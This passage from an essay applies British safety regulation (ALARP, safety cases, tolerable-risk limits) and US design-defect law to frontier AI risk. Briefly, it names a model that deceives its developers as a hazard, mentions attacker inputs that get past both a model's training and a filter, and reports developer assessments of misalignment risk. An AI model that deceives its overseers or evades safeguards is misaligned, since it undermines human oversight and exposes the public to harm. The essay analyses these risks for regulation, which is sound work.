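| Serious injuries | 40 × £140,000 | £1,400 |
| Slight injuries | 200 × £11,000 | £550 |
| Total | | £8,200 |

Eliminating the explosion is therefore worth £8,200. Because the consequences would be so severe, HSE applies a disproportion factor of 10, so the company might have to spend up to about £82,000. The company would have to justify using a smaller factor.

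The factor of 10 comes from a rule of thumb. In the 1980s, HSE told a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station that costs could be up to three times the benefits for risks to workers. For risks to the public, it gave a factor of 2 for low risks and 10 for high ones. HSE has no formula for risks in between.

The limit for preventing 20 deaths is as low as £82,000 because the chance of an explosion over the plant's whole life is only 1 in 4,000. The limit also depends heavily on that estimate. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, since-withdrawn guidance for major-hazard inspectors, put the uncertainty in accident frequencies at a factor of ten or more. If an explosion were ten times as likely as the company thought, the limit would be £820,000.

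The same arithmetic applies to the AI developer in the earlier example, who was deciding whether to delay a release for six weeks of testing. The delay would cost $30 million, a serious attack would do $2 billion of damage, and testing would remove two-thirds of the risk.

| Chance of attack without testing | Expected loss avoided | Hand formula | Disproportion factor of 2 | Disproportion factor of 10 |
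|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $40 million | Test | Test | Test |
| 1.2% | $16 million | Release | Test | Test |
| 0.3% | $4 million | Release | Release | Test |
| 0.1% | $1.3 million | Release | Release | Release |

A factor of 10 lowers the break-even probability from 2.25% to 0.225%, so the company would have to do the testing even if its experts disagreed about whether the chance is 3% or 0.3%. In the bottom row, the cost of $30 million is 2.25 times the limit of about $13 million. Under the checklist, if the inputs could be wrong by a factor of three, a gap that small is still not a compelling reason to skip the testing.

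The checklist also limits what goes into B. A company may count its own costs but not other people's, so the developer could not include what its users lose by waiting six weeks. This is a serious omission if the model would have been useful to hospitals, for example. The developer also could not treat a postponed sale as a lost one. If customers buy six weeks later, the cost is mainly the interest on the delayed payments.

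### Too lenient or too vague?

A 1989 European directive made employers responsible for workers' safety in every aspect of their work, but Britain had limited this duty to what was reasonably practicable. Agence Europe's *Court accepts "reasonably practicable" qualification in British legislation* (2007) reported that the European Commission regarded this phrase as an escape clause. In Case C-127/05, the Commission asked the European Court of Justice (2007) to declare that Britain had broken its obligations. The Court dismissed the case in June 2007. It held that the directive does not require employers to be liable when they are not at fault, according to a summary in New Law Journal's *Health and Safety* (2007).

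Critics in Britain have complained more about the word "gross". Elliott and Appleby point out that the 1974 Act does not define "reasonably practicable" and that Asquith did not apply his own test. Asquith acknowledged that the court had too little evidence about either the risk or the sacrifice. When the House of Lords considered "reasonably practicable" a few years later, in *Marshall v. Gotham*, none of the judges used the words "gross disproportion". In 2011 the Supreme Court decided *Baker v. Quantum Clothing*, about knitting workers who had lost their hearing. Lord Mance, in the majority, called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss" on the statute, though both dissenting judges referred to it.

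HSE concedes that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on what makes a cost grossly disproportionate. Regulators also differ in how they treat a precaution that costs somewhat more than it is worth. HSE presumes that the company should take it, while ORR, the rail regulator, leaves the decision to the company's professional judgment.

Elliott and Appleby, at the other extreme, argue that a crime should require a worse lapse than a civil claim for damages, so a company should be guilty only if the precaution it failed to take was worth far more than it cost. They suggest valuing a prevented death at about £0.5 million in criminal cases, a third of the figure that the transport department then used. This is a disproportion factor of one-third, which is more lenient than Hand's formula.

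The size of the factor may matter less in court than this argument suggests. *The Emergence of Cost-Benefit Balancing in English Negligence Law* (Gilles, 2002) reviewed decades of English cases and found that judges weigh risk against cost intuitively, without figures. It concludes that the choice between plain and disproportionate weighing may make little practical difference in most negligence cases. The burden of proof did make a difference in *Edwards*, where it fell on the Board, which lost because it had no calculation to offer. In the Benzene case the burden fell on the regulator, and the regulator lost.

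### The safety case

Operators of the most dangerous plants must make their ALARP argument in writing before anything goes wrong. Many do so in a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and regulations have required them for offshore oil and gas installations since 1992.

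The largest chemical sites submit a similar document, called a safety report. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which it has also withdrawn, reduced the argument to two questions for each possible major accident: "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" To answer the first, the operator lists every further measure it could take. It must then take each one or explain why the cost would be grossly disproportionate.

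Since 2024, researchers and companies have adapted the idea to frontier AI. The UK's AI Security Institute has researched safety cases, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety frameworks. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that much of this work uses the name without the method. They say that most published safety cases for frontier AI deal with deployment. The developer tests a finished model, finds no dangerous behavior or ability, and argues that it can release the model.

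In older industries, the safety case starts with the design and continues until the system goes out of service. Feakins and colleagues compare AI models with aircraft engines, which are safe to use because engineers made careful choices throughout development. Tests before release are only part of the evidence. For AI, a full safety case would cover decisions such as whether to remove information about weapons from the training data, or whether to build a model whose reasoning people cannot read. If it leaves out this history, a safety case can become what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document used to justify a decision someone has already made.

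They sketch an alternative whose main claim is that a frontier system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Under this claim they place two hazards, a model that deceives its developers and a model that helps people make weapons of mass destruction. For each hazard, the developer would need separate arguments and evidence for development, deployment and the period afterwards.

The criticism is partly fair, but most of the safety cases that Feakins and colleagues discuss are research sketches and proposals, and some of those do mention development. One proposes a separate safety case for pretraining, the first stage of training, though Feakins and colleagues object that this splits up decisions that affect one another. Companies may do something different internally.

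Starting earlier would not solve another problem. A safety case covers a particular use in a particular setting, but a general-purpose model has no single use or setting. A developer can argue that its model will not help anyone build a biological weapon, because that claim covers a single hazard across all uses. But it is much harder to argue that the model is acceptably safe for everything people will do with it.

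### ALARP for a model with one job

The method works well when a system has a single use. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a neural network that inspects X-ray images of welds. Three of the five researchers list HSE as an affiliation. In a test on 246 images, 169 of which showed a defect, the network passed nine of the defective welds as sound.

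The researchers put prices on each outcome. A human inspection costs £350, a repair between £500 and £3,000, and a failed weld tens or hundreds of thousands of pounds. They compared human inspection, full automation, and a hybrid in which a human checks only the welds that the network flags for the more serious defects. For a sound weld, the expected cost is £350 with human inspection and £44 with the hybrid. For a cracked weld, it is £1,350 with human inspection and £3,441 with the hybrid, because the network occasionally misses a crack. The hybrid is therefore the better choice only if about 85% or more of the welds are sound, assuming that the three kinds of defect are equally common. The comparison deliberately favors human inspection by assuming that inspectors never make mistakes.

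They also calculate that further testing of the network is worth at most £5,107 for 100 welds with one type of defect. Above that amount, testing costs more than it saves, and Di Francesco and colleagues regard the risk as ALARP. But this is Hand's stopping point, with a disproportion factor of 1. Under HSE's rule, the operator would have to continue until the cost was grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

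This example depends on knowing which decision the network's output will affect. Di Francesco and colleagues say that a model poses a risk only when someone acts on its output. They know what a missed crack costs and roughly how often one will be missed. The developer of a general-purpose model would need such figures for every use, including uses nobody has thought of yet.

### What carries over to general-purpose AI

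The presumption in favor of precautions applies even when the use is not fixed. A developer that knows of a safeguard that would reduce a serious risk should adopt it unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to that reduction. As the testing example showed, a large disproportion factor also makes the decision less sensitive to the exact probability. But the decision can still depend on which estimate is used, because estimates of the worst AI risks differ by far more than a factor of ten.

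Placing the burden of proof on the developer also makes sense, since the developer has most of the evidence. Unlike OSHA's original benzene policy, ALARP requires a company to show something it can prove, which is that the next precaution would cost far too much for what it achieves. ALARP also makes it easier for a claimant to name an omitted precaution, because the developer has to list the possible precautions in its safety case.

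But if the list of further measures is empty, ALARP has the same gap as negligence. Under HSE's withdrawn guidance for major hazards, a risk was ALARP when neither the operator nor the inspectors could think of a further reasonable measure. A dangerous model that nobody knows how to make safer could pass, unless the law also sets an upper limit on risk.

The duty to review precautions may be the most useful part for a technology that changes quickly. HSE expects companies to review their precautions when better ones become available or when evidence shows that a hazard is worse than they thought. For AI, that evidence could be a new way around the safeguards, or users connecting an old model to new tools. HSE accepts that companies cannot always bring old plant up to modern standards at a reasonable cost. A developer that runs a model on its own servers would have less of an excuse, because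 it can add a safeguard for all its users at once, whereas one that has published the model for download cannot recall the copies.

AI lacks the settled good practice that HSE relies on in most cases. Feakins and colleagues note that frontier AI has no established standards from which a developer could derive its safety requirements. They suggest that the capability thresholds AI companies set for themselves, which resemble the graded safety levels used for cars, could be a starting point. But each AI company writes its own thresholds, whereas carmakers can take their levels from an international standard. By HSE's reasoning, a strict policy at one or two companies would not bind the rest until a regulator had examined and recognized it.

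Without that shared baseline, an inspector would have to argue nearly every case from first principles, against a company that knows far more about its model. The National Coal Board was easier to judge because it already had supports in more than half of its roads, so the court could see what the missing precaution was and that a mine could afford it.

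## Numerical limits on tolerable risk: the Sizewell B nuclear inquiry

Under ALARP alone, a dangerous plant can pass if nobody knows how to make it safer. After a public inquiry into Sizewell B, a power station planned for the Suffolk coast, British regulators closed this gap for nuclear power by publishing the highest risk that anyone should have to bear.

### Tolerable and acceptable

Sir Frank Layfield, who ran the inquiry, reported in 1986. He thought the public had too little information to understand how regulators judged nuclear safety, and recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk. Until then, experts had rarely discussed the subject in public. Some believed the figures were too difficult for ordinary people to understand, and others thought public discussion would only provoke objections.

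HSE responded with a document for the general public, *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988). It published a revised version in 1992, after Michael Barnes led a second inquiry, this one into a proposed station at Hinkley Point.

HSE distinguished "tolerable", a new term in this context, from "acceptable". People accept a risk if they are prepared to take it more or less as it is. They tolerate a risk if they live with it to get some benefit, trust that it is being controlled, and expect the operator to keep reviewing it and reducing it where possible. HSE added that experts alone should not decide what is tolerable, because the people who bear the risk are entitled to a say.

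### The three regions

HSE divided risks into three regions, according to a person's chance of dying from the activity in a given year.

| Region | Workers | Public | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | The activity must stop or become safer, whatever its benefits, except in unusual circumstances |
| Tolerable if ALARP | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million | The operator must reduce the risk until further cost would be grossly disproportionate |
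| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million | The operator must maintain its precautions, but HSE does not usually ask for more |

HSE took these figures from risks that people already ran. A yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000 was about the most that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepted. Only fishermen and some small groups, such as divers and helicopter pilots, faced more. HSE set the public's limit ten times lower, partly because workers know about the risk and have some choice in taking it. That limit is close to the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. One in a million is roughly the chance of being electrocuted at home, which few people worry about.

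OSHA's benchmark of one death per 1,000 workers covers a 45-year working life. Someone who spent 45 years at the British limit would have about a 44 in 1,000 chance of dying from the work. The British figure is much higher because it marks the point at which HSE would normally forbid a risk, while OSHA's marks the point at which regulation may begin.

Barnes had proposed a stricter limit of 1 in 100,000 for members of the public. HSE adopted this as a benchmark for new nuclear stations, which could meet it, but kept 1 in 10,000 as the limit for large industrial plants in general. An AI regulator could likewise set stricter limits for new models as safeguards improve, without declaring every older model intolerable.

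In 2001, HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* extended the three regions to the other hazards that HSE regulates. HSE explained that a fixed limit gives everyone a minimum level of protection, which weighing costs against benefits cannot do, and its framework uses both. Britain's nuclear regulator, now the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), still treats the tolerability of risk as central to its approach.

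HSE conceded that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000, the yearly risk of death at work was about 1 in 21,000 in construction and 1 in 15,000 in mining and quarrying, both far below the limit for workers. HSE also treats the figures as guidelines. Gas in the home killed about one person in 1.5 million each year in the late 1990s, a risk in the broadly acceptable region. HSE still took action against landlords who skipped safety checks, because their tenants faced an above-average risk and the public was concerned.

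### Accidents that kill many people

The limits described so far concern individual risk, the chance that a particular person dies. Societal risk also accounts for how many people an accident could kill. A plant that might kill one neighbor and a plant that might kill a hundred can pose the same individual risk to each neighbor.

HSE's 2001 document therefore has a separate limit for a single major industrial activity, such as a chemical site. The risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure came from a study of industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers had judged the risk to people living nearby just tolerable after safety improvements. HSE warned that the limit might not suit very different dangers, such as a burst dam or a crush in a stadium.

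Regulators disagree about how much stricter the limit should be for larger accidents. HSE's guidance lowered the permitted frequency in proportion to the number of deaths (Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, 2018, *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*). The Dutch nuclear limit falls with the square of that number (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*).

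| Deaths in one accident | British limit for major hazard sites, per year | Dutch nuclear limit, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a billion |

The British column keeps expected deaths constant, at one per 100 years for each size of accident. The Dutch column reflects a judgment that one accident with 1,000 deaths is much worse than 1,000 accidents with one death each. The choice between these approaches could matter more than any other for AI, because the worst possible AI accidents are very large.

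HSE also tried to limit the total risk from a group of reactors. In 1988 it suggested that one considerable accident per 10,000 years across a modern program of reactors would be just tolerable. By 1992 it thought it difficult or impossible to say how many reactors would be too many, and preferred to limit the risk from each plant. AI regulators would have the same difficulty, since the total risk could grow with each release even if every model met its own limit.

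### How an engineer shows that a plant complies

Engineers cannot watch a reactor for 10 million years to see whether it fails once, so they calculate the chance of a rare accident from the chances of more common failures. The nuclear industry calls this method probabilistic safety analysis.

Engineers start by listing everything that could go wrong. An event tree traces each initial failure forward to its possible consequences, and a fault tree works backward from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. The engineers then give each failure a probability, based where possible on the operating history of similar equipment.

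In HSE's simplified example, the main pumps that supply water to a reactor's boilers fail about once in 100 years. The reactor should then shut down automatically, but the shutdown system fails about once in 100,000 attempts. The chance of both failures is

1/100 per year × 1/100,000 = 1 in 10 million per year

HSE's assessors would regard this as remote enough, provided that nothing could cause both failures at once. If a single power cut could stop the pumps and also disable the shutdown system, multiplying the two failure probabilities would give far too low a result. For the same reason, an assessor who asks for two emergency pumps may also want one to run on electricity and the other on steam.

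Engineers repeat this for thousands of sequences and add up the results. They estimate how often staff make mistakes from error rates in similar tasks, and use their own judgment where data are missing. After a plant opens, the operator must log significant incidents and periodically review its safety against modern standards. HSE warned against taking the final figure literally. "One in a million" means roughly that an accident is a hundred times less likely than the dangers people can judge from experience, such as dying on the road.

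In 1992, HSE would not accept that a computer system in a reactor would fail less often than about once in 10,000 demands. Engineers could not test every combination of inputs, and a hidden design fault would be present in every copy of the software. Writing two separate programs helped less than engineers had hoped, because independent programmers tended to make similar mistakes. HSE therefore wanted a simpler, hardwired shutdown system as a backup.

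Every step is harder for general-purpose AI, beginning with listing what could go wrong. A developer would need about 30,000 trials without a failure to be 95% confident that a safeguard fails less than once in 10,000 attempts, and the trials would have to resemble real use. Attackers look for unusual inputs and share the ones that work. If one trick gets past both the model's training and a separate filter, multiplying their failure rates understates the chance that both fail, as it would for two safety systems that the same power cut can disable.

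### The aviation limit

American aviation uses a much smaller limit. Koessler and colleagues cite a 1988 Federal Aviation Administration circular, under which failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. A single aircraft would have to fly continuously for about 114,000 years to complete a billion hours. Manufacturers therefore cannot show that they meet the limit by test flights alone, and have to calculate the risk from the failure rates of components, as nuclear engineers do.

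The aviation and nuclear figures are hard to compare because the aviation figure is per hour of use and the nuclear figure is per person per year. Suppose 10,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year, and their catastrophic failures, taken together, occur once per billion flight hours. There would be one failure about every 33 years. If the fleet grew tenfold, there would be one about every three years, although each aircraft would still meet the limit. Use of an AI model can grow tenfold much faster than an aircraft fleet can, so a limit per answer or per hour would need regular review.

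### Limits and targets

A numerical limit may encourage companies to aim only to meet it. HSE tried to prevent this by stating that employers must do better than the just-tolerable level wherever that is reasonably practicable. If a nuclear station exposed its neighbors to a risk of 1 in 11,000 a year, it would be within the limit for the public, but its operator would still break the law by leaving out a reasonably practicable precaution.

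Companies need risk targets so that engineers know how reliable to make each safety system. Stanley and colleagues, consultants who work with major hazard sites, found that companies often set these targets badly. Some confuse individual risk with societal risk, and others forget about ALARP while doing the calculation. HSE's limits cover all the dangers that a person faces from a site, so the target for one type of accident has to be lower, and companies commonly set it by dividing the limit by ten. Targets for two similar plants can differ by orders of magnitude.

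An AI developer would face the same problem on a larger scale. If it set a single limit on the risk of catastrophic harm from a model, it would have to divide that limit among cyberattacks, biological weapons and any other dangers it could identify, and reserve part of it for dangers it had missed.

### A billion users

Suppose that an AI system has a billion users, and that each has a one in a million chance of dying because of it in a given year. By HSE's individual standard, the risk is broadly acceptable. The expected number of deaths is

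1,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1,000 per year

With a billion users, the public limit of 1 in 10,000 per year would allow 100,000 deaths a year. To limit deaths to ten a year, the risk to each user would have to be 1 in 100 million, a tenth of the risk of being killed by lightning. HSE wrote in 2001 that a low average risk to each person can still add up to a total that society will not accept.

HSE's limit for large accidents would not apply if the 1,000 deaths happened separately, because no single event would kill 50 people. A 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a disaster that killed a million users would carry the same risk to each user and the same expected number of deaths, but such a disaster would be five times as likely as HSE allows for an accident that kills only 50.

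Some users can also face a much greater risk than the average. HSE assesses the risk to a hypothetical, especially exposed person, such as someone living close to a plant. If all 1,000 deaths occurred among a million especially vulnerable users, each would face a risk of 1 in 1,000, ten times the public limit. A developer would therefore need to know who was being harmed as well as how often. Those harmed could include people who had never used the system, such as patients killed by a cyberattack on a hospital.

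An AI system could cause a thousand deaths and still do more good than harm. HSE pointed out that electricity kills people every year but saves many more through lighting, heating and medical equipment. An AI system that gave good medical advice might also save more people than it killed. A regulator that wanted to limit total deaths would have to decide whether to subtract the lives saved, and whether a benefit to one group can justify a risk to another.

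### Risk thresholds for frontier AI

Koessler and colleagues propose that frontier AI developers adopt limits of this kind, which they call risk thresholds. A threshold might cap, in percentage points, how much a model may increase the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. They don't specify the cap or the amount of damage, because regulators have more legitimacy than companies to choose these figures.

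Most developers instead rely on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they promise to add safeguards or stop. These are easier to test, but two models with the same abilities can pose different risks, depending on who has access to them and how well society can defend itself. Koessler and colleagues argue that a risk threshold is better because it refers directly to the harm people care about. It also lets a company compare dangers on one scale, so it does not spend heavily on a small risk while neglecting a large one. And if the company chooses the threshold before it sees the estimate, it cannot decide afterward that whatever risk it found is acceptable.

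Koessler and colleagues object to deciding by risk thresholds mainly because the estimates are still too unreliable. There have been few incidents to learn from, and researchers do not understand well why models fail. The relevant information is also split between developers, who know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about potential attackers and the weaknesses of critical infrastructure. A company that wants to release a model also has a reason to produce a low estimate, and the uncertainty makes this easy. They suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies ask different outside experts to judge separate steps, such as obtaining a pathogen and releasing it.

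Their solution combines the two kinds of threshold:

1. The company or a regulator decides how much risk is too much.
2. Researchers map the ways in which a model's abilities could lead to that harm.
3. They use this map to estimate the level of ability at which the risk would become too high without further safeguards.
4. The company tests its models mainly against that level of ability.

Risk estimates can also inform a release decision directly, but they should not determine it. For example, a company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests, if the estimate is high. Koessler and colleagues would give the estimates more weight if they became more reliable.

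Deriving capability thresholds from risk estimates is a sensible compromise, although a poor estimate will produce a poor threshold. Outsiders can see the reasoning and check whether a model has crossed the threshold. Nuclear regulators also work with uncertain estimates, but they have decades of data on pumps and valves.

Another difficulty is choosing the baseline. Criminals already carry out cyberattacks, so a threshold would usually limit marginal risk, the risk a model adds. If the baseline includes competitors' models, each company can argue that its own adds little because the others are already dangerous. Koessler and colleagues warn that this could lead every company to behave recklessly.

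### Estimates published in 2025 and 2026

The most detailed recent figures concern cybercrime. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the number of attacks per year by the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage a successful attack does. It calculates this with and without AI, and takes the difference as the harm that AI adds. It starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year (90% confidence interval $100 billion to $1 trillion).

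Anterola and colleagues apply the method to a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, its developer would have to reduce criminals' effective access to about 1.5% of what they would have if the model were open to the public. This implies that public access would add about $67 billion of harm a year. They chose many of the inputs for illustration, so the figure is more an example of the calculation than an estimate of the risk. They still think the added harm from public access would exceed $1 billion a year even if cybercrime costs only $100 billion a year.

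They do not base their proposed minimum threshold on this calculation. A model would cross the threshold's lowest level by completing a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview had done by spring 2026. They found too little evidence to give any figure for biological weapons.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which combines estimates from human experts and language models, also warns against using its results directly for decisions without further validation. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that little research on frontier AI gives risk estimates, and that companies lack specific guidance on how to present them.

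In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed opinion on harm from AI among experts and people with a record of accurate predictions. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that they thought a major harmful event more likely than not by 2050. An even chance spread over 24 years is about 3% a year. This forecast covers the whole technology, so it cannot show whether a particular model exceeds a limit.

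Developers have tended to describe their risks in words. In a 2025 pilot report focused on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic called the risk of the model contributing to a catastrophe through its own misaligned actions "very low, but not completely negligible". In February 2026 the company also rated the catastrophic risk from models automating research and development as very low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the company had not adequately supported this rating.

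Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic harm in August 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company also disclosed that its biological weapons filters had been off for those 133 million chats over eleven months. Any risk estimate that assumed the filters were always on would have been wrong, as a reactor calculation would be if someone had disconnected the shutdown system. Even with the filters working, a "very low" risk could mean 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million, at opposite ends of HSE's scale.

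## Two tests for a defective design: Barker v. Lull (1978) and Soule v. General Motors (1994)

American courts have no numerical limit like HSE's for deciding whether a product is safe enough. Someone injured by a product can sue its maker without proving carelessness, but must show that the product was defective. When the danger lies in the design, every unit has it, so courts can't find the defect by comparing a bad unit with a good one. They use two tests instead. The consumer-expectation test compares the product's safety with what ordinary users expect, and the risk-utility test weighs the design's dangers against its benefits.

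### What an ordinary consumer expects

The consumer-expectation test comes from the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. The institute publishes Restatements, which summarize the case law of the fifty states as a set of rules. Restatements are not binding, but courts often adopt them. Section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, published in 1965, makes sellers strictly liable for harm from a product in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" to the user. Under an official comment to that section, a product is unreasonably dangerous if it is more dangerous than the ordinary consumer who buys it would expect.

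The drafters wanted to protect sellers of sugar, butter and liquor, which harm health in ways everyone knows about. The test also works well for manufacturing defects, where one unit differs from the maker's plan, because people don't expect, for example, a soda bottle to explode.

The section 402A test works less well when a danger is part of the design and easy to see. In 1972 the California Supreme Court heard a claim about a power lawn mower with an unguarded hole. Any buyer could see the hole, so under that test the maker could argue that the mower was no more dangerous than it looked. The court allowed the claim anyway. On the same day, in a case about a bread truck, it told California judges to stop using the words "unreasonably dangerous". It did not say what they should tell juries about defective designs until six years later, in Barker v. Lull, a case about a construction machine.

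### The loader at Santa Cruz

In August 1970, Ray Barker was operating a high-lift loader, a 17,000-pound machine that raises loads on forks, at a building site at the University of California, Santa Cruz. The regular operator had called in sick. He later testified that he had stayed away because the ground sloped too steeply for the loader, and that he had told his supervisor to get a crane. Barker had received little instruction and had used the machine only a few times. As he lifted lumber toward the second story, his coworkers thought the load was tipping and shouted at him to jump. He jumped, and a falling piece of lumber seriously injured him.

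Barker's experts said that the loader should have had outriggers (arms that reach to the ground and steady a machine), seat belts, a roll bar, an automatic lock on the leveling lever and a "park" position in the transmission. The maker's experts answered each point, arguing for example that outriggers would have turned the loader into a crane and that a seat belt would have made it harder to escape. The judge told the jurors that a design was defective if it was unreasonably dangerous for its intended use, and they found for the maker by ten votes to two.

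The Supreme Court of California's *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (1978) overturned that verdict and set out a new rule. A design is defective in either of two situations:

1. The injured person proves that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone used it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way.
2. The injured person proves that the design caused the injury, and the maker fails to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

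Consumer expectations thus became a "floor" for safety and no longer a "ceiling". A maker that meets them can still lose under California's risk-benefit test, which weighs a design's risks against its benefits. The court listed five things for a jury to consider: how serious the danger is, how likely it is, whether a safer design is mechanically feasible, what that design would cost, and what disadvantages it would have for the product and its users.

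These are roughly the quantities in the Hand formula. Seriousness and likelihood correspond to L and P, and the costs and disadvantages of the safer design make up B. But a jury applying *Barker* judges the product, with hindsight, rather than the maker's conduct as in a negligence case, so a maker that took every reasonable precaution can still be liable. The maker also has the burden of proof, as the National Coal Board did in *Edwards*, because it knows far more about the engineering than the injured person.

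The court also faulted the trial judge's instruction for mentioning only the loader's intended use. That might have led jurors to ignore an injury to a novice, whom the maker had not intended to operate the loader. But employers sometimes put novices on machines, and the maker could foresee that. This part of the rule, which covers foreseeable uses, suits general-purpose AI because it does not depend on the developer naming a purpose. A developer could not escape the rule by banning a use in its terms of service if it knew that many people would ignore the ban. The difficulty is that the foreseeable uses of a chatbot include almost anything people do with words.

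### The Camaro's wheel

*Barker* left open when a jury could rely on expectations alone. *Soule* resolved that question in a case about a car crash. In January 1984, Terri Soule was driving a Chevrolet Camaro when another car skidded into its path. The collision tore loose a bracket that held the left front wheel, and the wheel collapsed backward and crushed the floor under her feet. Soule broke both ankles, and a surgeon had to fuse the left one permanently.

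Soule blamed a weak weld and a frame that, unlike the Ford Mustang's, did nothing to stop the wheel from moving backward. General Motors (GM) replied that the Mustang's frame was not clearly safer in all kinds of crash, and that this crash would have broken Soule's ankles whatever the design. The trial judge let the jury use either *Barker* test, and the jury awarded Soule $1.65 million.

In *Soule v. General Motors Corp.* (1994), the Supreme Court of California held that the jury should have been told to apply only the risk-benefit test. Drivers don't know how a wheel bracket should perform when another car hits theirs at an angle and at a disputed speed. They do expect a car not to explode at a stoplight, lose its brakes on leaving the dealership, or catch fire in a collision at two miles per hour. The consumer-expectation test is only for dangers like these, which jurors can judge from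 everyday experience. The court still upheld Soule's award, because both sides had argued the case through experts and the jury had probably not relied on consumer expectations.

The limit matters because a maker has far fewer defenses under the expectation test. If a car explodes at a stoplight, its maker cannot call engineers to testify that the design was a sensible compromise. The injured person may also need very little evidence. In an earlier case, a passenger thrown from a bus seat during a sharp turn needed only photographs showing no grab bar within reach, since jurors know what buses are like.

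GM wanted the court to exclude complex products from the expectation test. The court refused, because even a very complex product can fail in a way that any user would recognize as wrong. It also said that if jurors have no experience of a specialized product, an expert may tell them what its regular users expect.

### Wade's factors and the alternative design

The best-known list of considerations for the risk-utility test is by John Wade, a law professor at Vanderbilt University. In a 1973 article, *On the Nature of Strict Tort Liability for Products*, Wade proposed seven:

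1. How useful the product is to its user and to the public.
2. How likely it is to cause injury, and how serious the injury would probably be.
3. Whether a safer substitute would meet the same need.
4. Whether the maker could remove the danger without making the product less useful or too expensive.
5. Whether users could avoid the danger by being careful.
6. Whether users are likely to know about the danger, either because it is obvious or because of warnings.
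7. Whether the maker could spread the cost of injuries through its prices or insurance.

Wade did not weight the factors, so two juries could agree on every fact and still reach different verdicts. The last factor is about who can best pay for an injury, which has little to do with whether the product is safe.

The list also mixes two comparisons that can give opposite answers. The first factor concerns the benefits of the whole product, while the fourth concerns the cost of one change to it. The useful comparison is between the product and the same product with the change. Almost any popular car does more good than harm compared with no car at all, so by that standard a maker could leave out a $10 part that would save hundreds of lives. An AI developer whose model helps millions of people could likewise excuse nearly any flaw.

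The American Law Institute adopted the comparison of risks and benefits in the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, published in 1998. Under section 2(b), the injured person must usually show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. The person does not need to build a prototype, because an expert can testify that the alternative was practical when the maker sold the product. The Restatement treats consumer expectations as one factor in the comparison, not as a separate test.

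| | *Barker*'s risk-benefit test | Restatement (Third) |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the burden of proof? | The maker, on whether benefits outweigh risks | The injured person, on whether a reasonable alternative existed |
| From what point in time does the jury judge the design? | With hindsight, at trial | By the risks that were foreseeable at the time of sale |
| What if no safer design exists? | The court left this open | The maker usually wins |
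| Can the injured person win on consumer expectations alone? | Yes, under *Barker*'s other test | Usually not |

The institute made exceptions for a few products, such as exploding novelty cigars, that are so dangerous and so useless that a claimant doesn't have to name an alternative design. A claimant also doesn't have to name one if the accident was of a kind that ordinarily happens because of a defect. This exception applies to much the same cases as California's example of the exploding car.

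States still differ. California has kept *Barker*. Connecticut's highest court rejected a draft of the new rule in 1997, partly because it would require injured people to present expert witnesses even in cases that jurors could decide without them.

### The Ford Pinto

Ford's Pinto, a small car designed to sell for no more than $2,000, shows what a comparison of designs involves. In May 1972, a six-month-old Pinto stalled on a California freeway and another car hit it from behind at 28 to 37 miles per hour. The Pinto's fuel tank burst and flames filled the car. The driver, Lilly Gray, died a few days later. Richard Grimshaw, a 13-year-old passenger, survived with burns over his entire body.

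Ford had put the tank behind the rear axle, with only nine or ten inches of space to absorb a crash. Its own tests had shown that the tank could rupture at about 20 miles per hour. According to the Court of Appeals of California's *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (1981), Ford could have chosen among many inexpensive changes:

| Change | Cost per car |
|---|---|
| Smooth rear axle housing, without the bolts that punctured the tank | $2.10 |
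| Shield between the axle housing and the tank | $2.35 |
| Stronger bumper | $2.60 |
| Reinforcing members in the rear structure | $4.20 |
| Nylon bladder inside the tank | $5.25 to $8.00 |
| Eight more inches of crush space | $6.40 |

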